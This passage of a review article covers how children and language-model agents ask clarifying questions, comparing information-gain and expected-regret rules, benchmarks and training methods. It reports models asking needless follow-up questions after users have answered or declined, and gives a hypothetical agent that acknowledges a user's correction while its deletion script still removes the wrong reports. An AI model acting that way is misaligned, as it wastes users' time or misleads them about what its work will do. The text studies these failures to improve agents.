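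The full procedure is slow. With another model, 100 animal games took about two and a half hours, compared with 26 minutes when the model asked questions without it. The procedure also seems to help less when the target is vague. In a second test, a model could ask five multiple-choice questions to find out what films a simulated user liked. The procedure improved its recommendations, but they were already fairly good without it. This test is closer to most clarifying questions than identifying a named animal is.

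### Good questions and poor shots

Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) used a version of Battleship in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*. A "captain" has 40 shots and 15 yes-or-no questions to find the ships on a grid of 64 squares. A "spotter" who can see the ships answers the questions. A program generates the hypotheses, which are many boards that fit what the captain has learned so far. A language model translates each question into code, and running the code on these boards shows how evenly the question divides them.

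Spotters make mistakes. When 42 people played the game in pairs, 92.5% of the answers were right. If a share ε of the answers is wrong, and p is the probability that the correct answer is "yes", a question's EIG becomes:

EIG = H(ε + (1 − 2ε) × p) − H(ε)

Here H(x) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability x. If one answer in ten is wrong, even a 50–50 split yields only 0.53 bits.

Picking the best of up to ten proposed questions raised EIG by as much as 0.227 bits per question. It also cut the share of questions from which the captain could learn nothing new, from 18.5% to 0.2% for Llama 4 Scout, a small model, and from 14.6% to 1.2% for GPT-4o.

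However, both models' scores for hitting ships, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by less than 0.03. Grand and colleagues suggest that the models could not use the extra information to choose better shots. When the program also picked the shots and decided when to ask, Llama's score rose from 0.37 to 0.76. It then beat the human players in 82% of comparisons on the same boards and beat GPT-5 in 67%.

GPT-5 gained no significant advantage from having the program choose its questions or shots. It probably already did something similar in its own reasoning. Like the human players, it rarely asked a redundant question. Today's leading models are stronger, so they may not need much of this machinery, at least in games with clear rules.

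### More bits, same decision

An agent can also choose a highly informative question that has no bearing on what it should do. Suppose the agent isn't sure whether to delete the oldest reports first or last, and either order is equally likely under each of the three readings. If it treats the order as part of what the user meant, it has six hypotheses. Asking "Should I start with the oldest?" then yields a full bit of information, more than any question about which reports to delete, even though the answer doesn't change which files are deleted.

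The table compares this question with two others, using the earlier penalties of 20 for deleting reports that should stay and 1 for leaving reports that should go. In the last column, the penalty for leaving reports that should go is 10 because a client can open the folder tonight.

| Question | EIG in bits | Expected regret afterwards | Expected regret if a client can look |
|---|---|---|---|
| No question | – | 0.17 | 1.67 |
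| Should I start with the oldest? | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1.67 |
| Only the finance ones? | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| Everything from before 2025? | 0.21 | 0.13 | 1.33 |

"Only the finance ones?" is the most useful question in both situations. But if the burden of answering is 0.5 for the user, the question is worth asking only when the client can look, because in the ordinary case it saves just 0.13. Expected information gain (EIG) is the same in both cases, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

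One remedy is to define the hypotheses by their results. Choudhury and colleagues suggest that an agent asked to write code should consider what the code will output, since many programs do the same thing. For the reports, each hypothesis would be a set of files to delete, and the question about order would score zero. Yang and colleagues' procedure has some of this advantage because it compares finished answers.

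This remedy still doesn't account for how much each answer matters to the user. In *Closing the Expression Gap in LLM Instructions via Socratic Questioning*, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a model to ask people about the scientific diagrams they want, with a reward that adds up the bits of uncertainty each answer removes. They weighted every bit equally, arguing that the most variable features deserve the most attention. But if colors vary more than layouts do, the reward favors asking about color, even when the user cares only about layout.

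An agent could instead calculate how much a question would reduce expected regret, but it would then need to know how bad each mistake is, as well as how likely each reading is. In Battleship, it is easy to say how bad a mistake is because a shot either hits or misses. Grand and colleagues' program picks the question with the highest EIG but asks it only if the answer is likely to improve the next shot by enough.

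### When the right reading is missing

All these calculations assume that the agent's list of readings includes the right one. Suppose the list omits the finance reading. The agent then gives a probability of 0.8 to deleting the ten reports from 2023 and 0.2 to deleting all 20, and asks, "Everything from before 2025?" A user who wants only the finance reports deleted truthfully says no. The agent's entropy drops to zero, and it deletes six reports that the user wanted to keep.

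A single model often lists too narrow a range of possibilities. Choudhury and colleagues asked a model 200 times to name a famous person who fitted two earlier answers, and most of the replies repeated a few names, such as Vincent van Gogh. They got more variety by asking for a whole list at once. Using several models can also help. In one of Yang and colleagues' three test sets, 88% of the requests needed clarification. Using repeated answers from one model flagged 34% of the requests as needing it, while using single answers from five models flagged 73%. On the other two sets, however, the five-model method flagged too many.

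Testoni, Bernardi and Ruggeri (2023), in *The Efficiency of Question-Asking Strategies in a Real-World Visual Search Task*, analyzed about 19,000 successful games in which one player asked questions to find out which object in a photograph the other had been assigned. They used a computer model to work out which objects each answer ruled out. While more than one object remained, about a quarter of the players' questions had an expected information gain (EIG) of zero, meaning that no answer would have ruled out any of the remaining objects.

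In photographs with many objects, 9% of players' opening questions could not rule anything out, such as "Is it an animal?" when every candidate was an animal. The rate was 2% for a program that divided the objects at random. Players also asked roughly one extra question after the answers had already singled out an object, usually to confirm it.

Testoni and colleagues suggest that the opening questions establish common ground by checking that both players are considering the same objects. This is a hypothesis, because they didn't ask the players why they opened with those questions. The official list of objects may also have differed from what a player saw. When students listed the objects in some of the photographs, their counts differed from the official ones by about 1.5 objects on average. If a player was also considering a chair, "Is it an animal?" was an informative question.

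Under either explanation, the question can reveal that the list is wrong, but an EIG calculated from that same list doesn't include this benefit. An agent might ask, "You want these gone for good, right?" If all three of its readings involve permanent deletion, the question has an EIG of zero, even though the answer could reveal that the user wanted the reports moved to an archive. Open questions such as "Which ones do you mean?" can also reveal that the list is wrong. Choudhury and colleagues included "none of the above" among the answers to every question about films.

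### When the user can't answer

A user who took over the folder yesterday may not know which of the reports came from finance. If they answer "Only the finance ones?" wrongly one time in ten, the question's EIG falls from 0.65 to 0.31 bits under the formula from the Battleship study. The agent should then look for a question this user can answer more reliably, perhaps by showing the file names and asking which ones to delete.

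To find such a question, the agent must estimate what the user knows. Choudhury and colleagues' second term can represent this in principle, but the probabilities come from the language model, and a question that is easy for the model may be hard for the user. Grand and colleagues set the error rate at 10% for every question and suggest that a better system would learn how reliable each person is. Their formula also treats errors as random, but a user who misunderstands the word "finance" will probably give the same wrong answer when the agent asks again.

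### Where children and models get stuck

Choosing an informative question involves listing hypotheses, composing questions and picking one. Children struggle most obviously with composing, since many five-year-olds can pick the better of two questions long before they can come up with good ones. Listing is also hard for them, and even seven-year-olds did badly when they had to think of the possible reasons without cards.

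GPT-4o had less trouble writing questions than choosing among them. It reached 93% on animals when it wrote all the questions and the program chose which to ask, but 70% when it did the choosing too. Its biggest problem was keeping a list of candidates that agreed with the answers so far. The comparison with children is loose, because picking from 15 questions is harder than picking from two, and the five-year-olds could see all the possible reasons in a picture book.

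Young children and GPT-4o need different kinds of help. Young children benefit from cards they can point to. GPT-4o could put questions into words, but it needed a program to check its list and do the arithmetic. In Twenty Questions, experimenters also do the checking for children when they cross out cards.

GPT-5's results in Battleship suggest that newer models need this help less. But a procedure for choosing questions is of little use to an agent that hardly ever asks any, like some of the web-search agents Tao and colleagues tested.

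## Using the answer and knowing when to stop

After the user replies, the agent must work out which interpretations the reply rules out and whether to ask anything else. If the user says "yes" to "Only the finance ones?", the agent knows which reports to delete, and more questions about them would waste the user's time. Children often keep asking after they have enough information. Language models sometimes do too, but they also make the opposite mistake of guessing before they have enough.

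### One more question, to be sure

In *Sources of Developmental Change in the Efficiency of Information Search*, Ruggeri, Lombrozo and colleagues (2016) gave 7-year-olds, 10-year-olds and university students an earlier version of the faraway-planet game that Chai, Xu and colleagues used with preschoolers. The 16 objects again formed groups within groups. For example, half were animals, half of the animals were birds, and the birds were two owls and two parrots. In the first experiment, players could ask about a whole group at once.

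The experimenter answered "yes", "no" or "some". If she said "some" for birds and "no" for owls, only the parrots were left, and a player who then asked about parrots learned nothing new. In a second experiment, different players could not ask questions and tested one object at a time. Everyone played three games.

| | 7-year-olds | 10-year-olds | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per game | 4.92 | 4.38 | 3.36 |
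| Needless questions per game | 1.28 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| Players who asked a needless question at least once | 83% | 70% | 52% |
| Objects tested per game | 7.79 | 5.96 | 4.11 |
| Needless tests per game | 2.23 | 1.17 | 0.09 |
| Players who made a needless test at least once | 86% | 87% | 48% |

(The adults' 0.09 looks too low. Ten of the 22 adults made a needless test, and one each over three games would already come to 0.15.)

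Needless questions account for about three-fifths of the difference between the youngest children and the adults in the first experiment. The rest comes from the children's less informative questions earlier in the game. The best first question was about one of the two largest groups. Adults started with it in an average of 1.87 of their three games, and 7-year-olds in 0.41.

Some children said they thought they knew the answer but would ask once more "to be sure". This is a little surprising, because children of this age tend to be overconfident. The wish for confirmation also can't explain all the needless questions. A child who suspects the parrots and asks about them hears "yes", but only 30% of the 7-year-olds' needless questions got a "yes", and only 2% of the 10-year-olds' did. Most of the time, the children were asking about groups that earlier answers had excluded.

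Perhaps the children had lost track of which answers were still possible. They probably hadn't forgotten the earlier results, since players put a green or red frame around the objects after every answer and could see the results so far. But the frames mark objects, and a child still has to work out what they mean for the groups. If one owl has a green frame and one parrot has a red one, the answer can't be "birds" or "animals", so it must be "owls". A child who doesn't draw that conclusion will keep testing.

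Children may also have considered answers that the researchers did not count, such as "owls and goldfish". Asking about goldfish would then make sense even after a child was sure about the owls, and the reply would usually be "no", which fits the data well. However, Ruggeri and colleagues point out that no child proposed such a mixture as the solution.

Finally, children may not fully trust the answers. Suppose two groups are left and one answer in ten is wrong. After the first answer, asking the same question again still yields 0.21 bits of information. The experimenter was always right, but adults outside the laboratory are sometimes wrong, so some double-checking is a reasonable habit. In the 2013 study by Legare and colleagues, about 20% of preschoolers' questions asked for information they already had, and the children who asked more of these questions did better overall.

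The experiments can't separate these explanations. There was also no penalty for extra questions, although the players were told to use as few as possible. But the lack of a penalty probably isn't the main reason for the extra questions, because the preschoolers in Chai, Xu and colleagues' study kept checking even though they had to give up a token for each card.

### Whom to ask, and what to do with a poor answer

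Preschoolers prefer to ask people who are likely to know. As evidence, Ruggeri and colleagues cite several studies, including two by Mills and colleagues (2010 and 2011). They also cite Birch and colleagues (2008), who found that three- and four-year-olds consider how often someone has been right before, and Einav and Robinson (2011), who found that four-year-olds can tell a person who knows the answer from one who merely gets it right.

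The best person for an agent to ask depends on what information is missing. Only the user can say whether "old" was supposed to include the sales reports. But if the user took over the folder yesterday, a colleague who wrote the reports is more likely to know which ones came from finance. An agent that asks the user both questions may get a confident but wrong answer to the second.

Children also judge the answers they get. Frazier, Gelman and Wellman (2009) found that when young children asked an adult for an explanation and got one, even two- and three-year-olds tended to agree or ask a follow-up question. When they didn't get one, they tended to repeat the question or offer their own explanation.

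An agent should be more careful than a child about filling in the rest of a vague reply itself. A child who makes up a reason for the rain does no harm, and an adult may correct the mistake. An agent may delete files based on its own guess.

### When another question is worth asking

Expected regret, the average loss from acting now instead of with full information, also gives a rule for stopping. Let R be the expected regret of the best available action. Another question is worth asking if:

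R(now) − Σ P(answer) × R(after that answer) > penalty for asking

If no question passes this test, the agent should act, even if it is still unsure what the user meant. (The rule looks only one question ahead, so it can stop too early when two questions would help together but neither would help alone.)

In the example where a client can open the folder tonight, the penalties are 10 for leaving reports that should go, 20 for deleting reports that should stay, and 0.5 for asking. Suppose the agent can't move everything to a private archive, which would be better than asking. It asks, "Only the finance ones?" and the user replies, "Mostly, yeah."

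Someone who wanted only the finance reports deleted would usually say yes. Suppose 20% of these users would instead say "Mostly, yeah", as would 40% of those who mean all ten reports from 2023 and 20% of those who mean all 20 old reports. After that answer, Bayes' rule changes the probabilities of the three readings from 0.83, 0.13 and 0.03 to 0.74, 0.24 and 0.03. Entropy rises from 0.77 to 0.97 bits, so a particular answer can increase uncertainty even though asking a question can't increase it on average.

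| Situation after "Mostly, yeah" | Expected regret now | After a clear answer to a follow-up | Saving | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A client can look tonight | 2.65 | 0.29 | 2.35 | Ask again |
| Ordinary case, where leaving reports costs 1 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.24 | Delete the 4 finance reports |

The follow-up question, "Should the 2023 sales reports go too?", is narrower than the first, and "mostly" would be an odd reply to it.

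The user may also refuse to help by saying, "Whatever you think." The saving of 2.35 then applies only if the next question gets a clear answer. If the chance of a clear answer is below 21%, the expected saving is less than 0.5, and the agent should stop asking. It can delete the four finance reports and tell the user that the client can still see the others. The agent doesn't need a fixed limit on the number of questions, because each unhelpful reply lowers the chance that the next one will be useful.

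Deciding what information is necessary can be difficult even for people with plenty of time. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes a set of conversations in which the user reveals one requirement per turn, with a label on each turn showing whether the model has enough information yet. Eight people checked the conversations and found a systematic mistake in the lists of necessary facts, which included some that only confirmed what anyone would have assumed. Under the original labels, a model would have been rewarded for asking needless questions about those facts.

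### Users who don't cooperate

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ClarifyMT-Bench*, tested how ten language models deal with good and bad replies. Their test covers five kinds of ambiguity:

- The words have several meanings, as in "Please tell me about the seal."
- The goal is unclear, as in "Help me write a report."
- The request leaves out a place, a time or which person it concerns.
- The user assumes knowledge that the model may not have, or uses a word like "good" without saying what counts as good.
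- The user's replies create new confusion.

The first four kinds include 1,020 opening requests. The fifth comes from six simulated users, who each answer a clarifying question differently. The model must then ask again or answer. The examples below come from a request to plan a three-day trip, and the percentages show how often models made the right choice.

| Reply | Example | Right choice | Average of ten models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen2.5-7B |
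|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | Kyoto, with dates, budget and interests | Answer | 66% | 37% | 97% |
| Vague | Somewhere in Japan, in early spring | Ask | 77% | 95% | 37% |
| Off topic | Asks whether Japan is safe | Ask | 84% | 96% | 60% |
| Contradictory | Wants it cheap, then fancy | Ask | 79% | 92% | 42% |
| Factually wrong | Wants to stay in Kyoto near the Eiffel Tower | Ask | 73% | 94% | 39% |
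| Refusal | Tells the model to just make the plan | Answer | 44% | 36% | 73% |

After the user replied, most of the ten models too often asked another question instead of answering, both with helpful users and with users who wanted to move on. On average, they asked again after a third of the precise replies and more than half of the refusals. Luo and colleagues conclude instead that models tend to answer too early. That is true of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that usually answered no matter what the user said, and to some extent of the opening requests, where the ten models answered about 23% of the time without asking a question.

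These models asked far more often than those Su and Cardie tested, probably because the prompt told them to choose between answering and asking, and to ask if anything essential was missing. Some of the extra questions may also have been sensible, since a traveler who gives dates and a budget for Kyoto still hasn't said where they are coming from.

Luo and colleagues also report that accuracy falls from the first turn to the second. The scoring may explain part of this fall. For all ten models, multiplying the first-turn score by the model's average across the six users gives a result within one percentage point of the second-turn score. This suggests that a model got credit on the second turn only if it had also been right on the first.

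The right choices in this test don't depend on the stakes. In principle, the model should stop once the user has supplied every necessary detail and nothing conflicts. By that standard, an agent that hears "Mostly, yeah" should always ask again. Under the expected regret rule, however, it should ask when a client can look tonight but act when a mistake is easy to fix. A refusal is easier to accept for a holiday plan than for a permanent deletion.

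Luo and colleagues improved the results with a program that makes the model work in stages. The model marks each detail as supplied, missing or conflicting, guesses the kind of user, and then decides what to do next. With Llama-3.1-8B, the share of right choices rose from 44% to 82% after refusals, but only from 48% to 58% after precise replies. Guessing the kind of user helps the model judge whether another question is likely to get a useful answer.

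### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Even a model that gets clear answers may fail to use them. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces. One instruction was a math problem about a boy making snowballs. A simulated user first asked how long it would take him to get ready for a snowball fight, then revealed one fact at a time: how many he makes per hour, how many he needs and how fast they melt. If the model asked a question, the user tried to choose a piece that fitted it.

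Across six kinds of task, 15 models scored 39% lower on average when an instruction arrived in pieces over several messages than when they got it all at once. When all the pieces came in a single message, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so splitting the text explains little of the drop.

Models could often still do the tasks, but they became much less consistent. The researchers ran each conversation ten times. Models' scores in their best runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100.

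Early answers seem to cause much of the trouble. In the math and programming tasks, conversations scored 30.9 when the model first tried to answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. This comparison may exaggerate the effect, because a conversation ended as soon as the model was right, so a successful first attempt could count as late even if it came after only a few turns.

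Better evidence comes from a test in which GPT-4o got a second chance. After the conversation, the user repeated all the pieces in one message and asked for a new answer:

| How GPT-4o received the instruction | Average score |
|---|---|
| All the pieces in one message | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated each time | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then all of them again at the end | 76.6 |

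In the last row, the final message contained everything the model needed, yet the model scored 14 points lower than when it saw the same information without the earlier conversation. The model's own replies in that conversation are probably the cause. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) supports this explanation. Removing the model's past replies from the conversation restored part of the lost performance on math problems, and in some conversations a detail the model had invented early on led to a wrong final answer.

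Laban and colleagues report in the 2026 version of their paper that telling models to expect incomplete instructions over several turns raised scores by only about one point. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, had more success with a separate program that rewrites the user's messages as one explicit instruction. They argue that the models are capable enough and that the communication between user and model fails. Training also helps, and *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes this type of failure as "largely closeable".

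Laban's team later tested newer models, from GPT-5 onward, and found that the average loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (February 2026). On Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%. More capable models have come out since, so the loss may now be smaller. The simulated users were easier to work with than many real ones, because they never changed their minds and always eventually supplied everything the model needed.

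### Recognizing the two failures in a transcript

A question is needless if its answer can't change what the agent does. To find such questions, a reader can list the files the agent would delete after each possible reply. If the lists are all the same, the question was needless. Questions that the user has already answered and rewordings of earlier questions are easier to spot.

A last check before a permanent deletion can be worthwhile even when it looks needless, because the user may have misunderstood an earlier question. The reader's list of possible replies should therefore include surprising ones as well as expected ones.

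An agent that sticks with an early guess is harder to spot, because each of its replies may look like progress. Suppose the agent responds to "Delete the old reports" by writing a script that removes everything from before 2025. The user says the sales reports should stay, and the agent adds an exception for them. The user then says, "I only meant 2023." The agent thanks them and changes the description at the top of the script. It now has all the information it needs and has acknowledged every message, but the script still removes reports from other years.

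The first sign is a full answer that comes before the necessary details. The second is a condition in the result that the user never stated, like the 2025 cutoff in this script. Another is patches piling up on an old draft. In the experiments by Laban and colleagues, even the correct programs were 27% longer when the instructions had come in pieces. Requirements from the middle of the conversation are the most likely to go missing. When models summarized documents that arrived over eight turns, 20% of their citations were to documents from the last turn, compared with 8% each for the second and third turns.

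Users often notice the problem and repeat themselves, but that may not help. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß found in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* that some models almost completely resisted appropriate corrections, while others were easily persuaded of anything. An easily persuaded agent would drop its early guess, but might also drop a correct answer when the user makes a mistake.

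To check whether an early guess affected the result, someone can copy all of the user's requirements into one message and start a new conversation. If the new script differs in what it deletes, something in the old conversation probably affected the first script, although one repeat isn't conclusive because a model's output varies from run to run. Laban and colleagues recommend the same step to users as a remedy. The new conversation has to happen before the agent runs the script, because it can't restore deleted reports.

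## Teaching children and models to ask well

Psychologists have tried to improve children's questions with short activities before a game, while AI researchers have mostly changed what models get rewarded for in training. Both approaches can work, but learners often improve only at the kind of task they practiced, and models trained to ask may start asking about requests that were clear.

### Explaining the evidence first

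Many five-year-olds can recognize a good question but can't come up with one, perhaps because they don't think of features that several possibilities share. In *Effects of explanation on children’s question asking*, Ruggeri, Xu and Lombrozo (2019) tested whether explaining some evidence beforehand would help. In two experiments, 168 children aged four to seven played a game about Loma, a monster who gets a tummy ache from one kind of treat. The children saw eight cupcakes and eight other treats, and asked yes-or-no questions to find out which kind caused the tummy ache, which was always cupcakes.

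The first experiment had three groups. Two started by looking at what four other monsters had eaten. Each monster had felt ill after four treats and fine after four others. One of these groups had to explain why, without being told whether they were right. The other pointed to the treats that had and hadn't caused a tummy ache. The third group went straight to the game.

| Age | Measure | Explained | Only pointed | Went straight to the game |
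|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Questions needed | 3.7 | 11.4 | 8.9 |
| About 6 | Share of questions about a single treat | 30% | 92% | 79% |
| 7 (second experiment) | Questions needed | 6.7 | 8.6 | – |
| 7 (second experiment) | Share of questions about a single treat | 39% | 69% | – |

Explaining made no reliable difference for four- and five-year-olds. In the first experiment, the children who explained also spent about twice as long on the evidence as those who pointed. The second experiment removed this difference in time by having the pointing group point twice. Explaining still helped seven-year-olds, though less than it had helped six-year-olds.

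Younger children may have failed to benefit because they could rarely find an explanation. In the second experiment, four-year-olds correctly explained an average of 0.4 of the four monsters' tummy aches, while seven-year-olds explained 1.8.

It isn't clear how general the benefit was, because cupcakes had also made one of the practice monsters ill. In the second experiment, children who mentioned cupcakes while explaining needed 6.3 questions on average, compared with 9.9 for those who didn't. Some children may have started the game with a good guess rather than a better way of asking. A second game with different objects could have distinguished between these explanations.

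### Naming the features

An adult can also tell children which features to ask about. Ruggeri, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *How to Help Young Children Ask Better Questions?*, tested this with 125 children aged four to six, who had to find out which kind of monster turned on a music machine. The 16 monsters had two patterns, four shapes and eight colors, so the best first question was about pattern. All the children practiced first and gave up a token for each question. For about half of them, the experimenter also said that the answer might depend on the monsters' pattern, shape or color, and listed the options for each.

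Of the children who got this help, 41% asked about color first, the least informative of the three features, compared with 63% of the other children. The children who got help also needed fewer questions. Afterwards, 73% of them could say what distinguished the successful monsters, compared with 46% of the others.

But the experimenter always named pattern first, so a child who just repeated the first suggestion would have asked the best opening question without comparing anything. Ruggeri and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't vary the order. They also found that the help mainly moved children away from the least informative questions and didn't lead them to search in the best way. The video-call experiments by Swaboda and colleagues also suggest that knowing the features' names isn't enough.

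Earlier attempts at training had mixed results. In a 1970s experiment by Denney, children watched an adult play Twenty Questions. Six-year-olds didn't change how they asked questions. Eight-year-olds copied whichever adult they had seen, including one who tested one object at a time. Ten-year-olds copied only the adult who asked about shared features, but the benefit was gone a week later.

### Watching a misunderstanding

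The activities above help children who already know that they need to ask. *Enhancing Preschoolers' Understanding of Ambiguity in Communication* (Carmiol and Vinden, 2013) addresses the earlier step of noticing that a message is unclear. The final sample was 46 three- and four-year-olds. In each round, an experimenter hid one of three toys, such as a plate, a spoon or a cup, in a box while one doll watched. That doll then told a second doll either "the plate is in the box" or just "it's in the box", and the child said whether the second doll now knew what was inside. Before training, all 46 children said every time that the second doll knew, even when it had only been told "it's in the box".

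Over two sessions, the children then watched 12 such exchanges, eight of them unclear. In one group, the listening doll never reacted to the message. In another, it said whether it knew what was in the box. In the third, it also explained the problem after an unclear message, saying that the speaker hadn't told it which toy was in the box and asking about each toy in turn. A few days later, the children judged two clear and two unclear messages:

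| What the listening doll said in training | Children who judged all four messages correctly | Children who misjudged a clear message |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Whether it knew | 3 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Whether it knew, and what was missing | 8 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

When children heard only that the doll didn't know, many began to doubt clear messages too. Two-thirds of the practice messages were unclear, so these children may have learned that "it doesn't know" was the safest answer. Children who heard what was missing could tell which messages were unclear.

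The third group heard both a reason and examples of clarifying questions, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. It also didn't test whether the children asked more questions themselves. No group did better than the others on a later task about partly covered pictures, where the ambiguity was visual.

### Why training can discourage questions

Developers commonly train language models by showing people two replies to the same conversation and making the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Suppose a rater sees the request "Delete the old reports, such as these two" and two possible replies. One says that the four finance reports are gone, and the other asks which reports the user means. The first looks like finished work. The rater never sees what would have happened after the question, so the rating doesn't account for the benefit of asking.

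In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024), Zhang, Knox and Choi speculated that this is why models assume one reading and answer confidently. There is some supporting evidence. A study by Shaikh and colleagues, cited in *STaR-GATE* (2024), found that models trained on human preferences were less likely to ask follow-up questions.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy was to judge a question only after the user had answered it and the model had replied again. Their method works roughly as follows:

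1. Collect several people's intended meanings for the same request.
2. Let each person answer the model's clarifying question, and let the model respond.
3. Count how many people end up with the answer they wanted.
4. Compare this with the number who would have been satisfied by an immediate answer. If the numbers are equal, prefer the immediate answer.

Ten users might each ask a model to delete the old reports. Six mean the finance reports, three mean everything from 2023, and one means everything from before 2025. Deleting the finance reports immediately gives six users what they wanted. Asking a question first is better if it leads to the right result for nine. If all ten had meant the finance reports, asking could at best have matched the result of deleting them immediately, and the model would learn to act without asking.

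Zhang and colleagues used simulated users and factual questions. Their method raised three small models' scores for giving each user the intended answer by about 4 to 5 percentage points compared with standard preference training. It also improved decisions about when to ask by about 3%. These gains are modest, but the method showed that developers could reward useful questions without rewarding every question.

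In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) also judged questions by their results, but used everyday requests with no single right answer, such as one for a pasta recipe. One model asked the questions. A second played a user with a detailed personality, and a third, which could see that personality, wrote an ideal reply. For each request, the researchers simulated ten conversations and kept the one that made the ideal reply most probable. They trained the first model on the questions in these conversations, then repeated the process. After two rounds, its final replies beat the original model's on 72% of tasks.

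### Copying someone who knows too much

A simpler approach would be to write examples of good conversations and train a model to imitate them. This can go wrong if whoever wrote the examples knew things the model will not know.

When Andukuri and colleagues trained their model directly on the ideal replies, it started making things up. The writer of those replies knew the user's tastes, including some that never came up in the conversation, so a model that imitates the replies learns to mention personal details it hasn't been told. The researchers got better results by training the model on its own replies to the best conversations.

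Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) faced a similar problem in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*. They used writing tasks from professionals in 25 fields, such as planning a year of math lessons. The model received the goal and basic facts, but not the recommended procedure or the required format. It could ask a simulated user up to five questions. GPT-4o then wrote the document, and another model graded it against a checklist.

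Training on invented conversations lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 0.50 to 0.46 and GPT-4o's from 0.51 to 0.47. The model that invented the conversations could see the hidden information, so its questions may have seemed sensible only to someone who already knew what was missing. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

Reinforcement learning worked much better. A question earned a reward of 1 if the simulated user needed any of the hidden information to answer it, and 0 otherwise. This training raised Qwen's score to 0.65. Three human judges compared its questions with those of OpenAI's o3-mini on 30 tasks. They preferred Qwen's in 62% of comparisons and o3-mini's in 20%.

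But some of the questions Qwen generated would have the user do the model's work. For the math lessons, one question was how to create a "flexible lesson-plan framework" that adapts to students' understanding during class. The simulated user could answer because it had an expert's procedure, but a real teacher might have hoped to get the answer from the model. The human judges were told to look for questions that inspire new ideas, so their preference doesn't show whether busy users would want to answer these questions.

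The reward also gives all hidden information equal weight. Because every task had something missing, the model could not learn when it didn't need to ask.

### Points for asking about the right thing

In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) used more specific rewards. They took exam questions with known answers, removed or blurred important details, and listed what was missing. A judge model then checked which missing details each clarifying question covered.

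| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers while it should still be gathering information | −2 |
| Asks about none of the missing details | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of them | 0.8 |
| Asks about all of them | 1 |
| Gives the right answer on the last turn | 1 |
| Gives a wrong answer on the last turn | −1 |
| Is still asking on the last turn | −2 |

This training raised the accuracy of the same small Qwen model on incomplete questions from 33% to 62%. The model obtained every missing detail before answering in 68% of cases, up from 21%. Google's older Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 57% of the time but obtained every detail in only 12% of cases. It presumably guessed well or didn't need every detail.

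The gain in accuracy probably overstates how much better the model got at asking questions. Its score also rose from 65% to 94% on ordinary medical exam questions with nothing missing. Better clarifying questions can't explain that, so the training must have improved its answers in other ways. The model also obtained more of the missing details, which is better evidence that its questions improved, though the judge model that gave the rewards also graded the test.

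A second version of the model learned to correct false claims in users' questions. When a question contained false claims, 89% of the model's answers came after it had dealt with all of them, up from 19%. However, in 46% of conversations it asked at least one more question after everything had been resolved.

### What too much practice at asking does

Zhao and colleagues also tested their models on a set of clear and vague tasks from another benchmark:

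| Model | Asked about vague tasks | Acted directly on clear tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen | 65% | 100% |
| Trained on missing details | 94% | 63% |
| Trained on false claims | 100% | 50% |

These figures are rough. The percentages for clear tasks are all multiples of one-eighth, and those for vague tasks are multiples of one-seventeenth, which suggests there were only about eight clear tasks and 17 vague ones.

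The rewards make this result unsurprising. Training used questions that researchers had made incomplete or misleading, and an early answer lost 2 points even if it was correct. Such training does little to teach a model that a request can be complete. The published formula also keeps a detail on the list after the user has supplied it, so asking about it again could earn another 0.8 points.

Whether this matters depends on how many requests are vague. Suppose that 10 of every 100 requests are vague and the rates in the table hold. The model trained on missing details would then ask questions on about three more vague requests and about 34 more clear ones than the original model. If each needless question carries the earlier penalty of 0.5, the 34 questions add up to 17, which is still less than the penalty of 20 for one wrong deletion. The extra questions could therefore be worthwhile for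 an agent that permanently deletes files, but an agent that suggests recipes would soon lose its users by asking them.

In *STaR-GATE*, a model trained only on questions got worse at answering. Andukuri and colleagues warn that such a model may forget how to respond and just keep asking questions. They prevented this by also training the model on its own final replies, so that it practiced using what the user had told it.

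Developers can also include clear requests and reward the model for acting on them. Zhang and colleagues' tie rule does this, as does Li, Wu and Meng's reward, which depends on whether each request was ambiguous. The doll experiment suggests that clear examples may not be enough if the feedback is vague. A third of its practice messages were clear, yet many children who heard only whether the doll knew still came to doubt clear messages.

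### Learning from a program that calculates

In the methods described so far, a language model had to discover good questions by trial and error or copy them from another model. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (Li, Chang and Garcia, 2026) instead uses a small program as the teacher. The program keeps a probability for every hypothesis, updates those probabilities after each answer and asks the question with the highest expected information gain (EIG). Unlike the writers of the invented conversations, it has access only to what the answers have revealed.

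The student was Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). It learned three games:

- In Circuit Decoding, the player has to work out three hidden circuits, each of which turns three on-off inputs into one output. The player can test 18 of the 24 possible combinations of circuit and input, then has to state all 24 outputs.
- In Movie Recommendation, the player asks a simulated user to compare ten pairs of films, then recommends one of 40 others.
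- In Word Guess, the player has to find one of 40 words, and learns after each guess which letters were right.

One version of the student learned only the program's questions and final decisions. Another also learned to write down the program's beliefs, such as which words were still possible, before each move.

| Game and measure | Before training | Questions and decisions only | With written beliefs | The program |
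|---|---|---|---|---|
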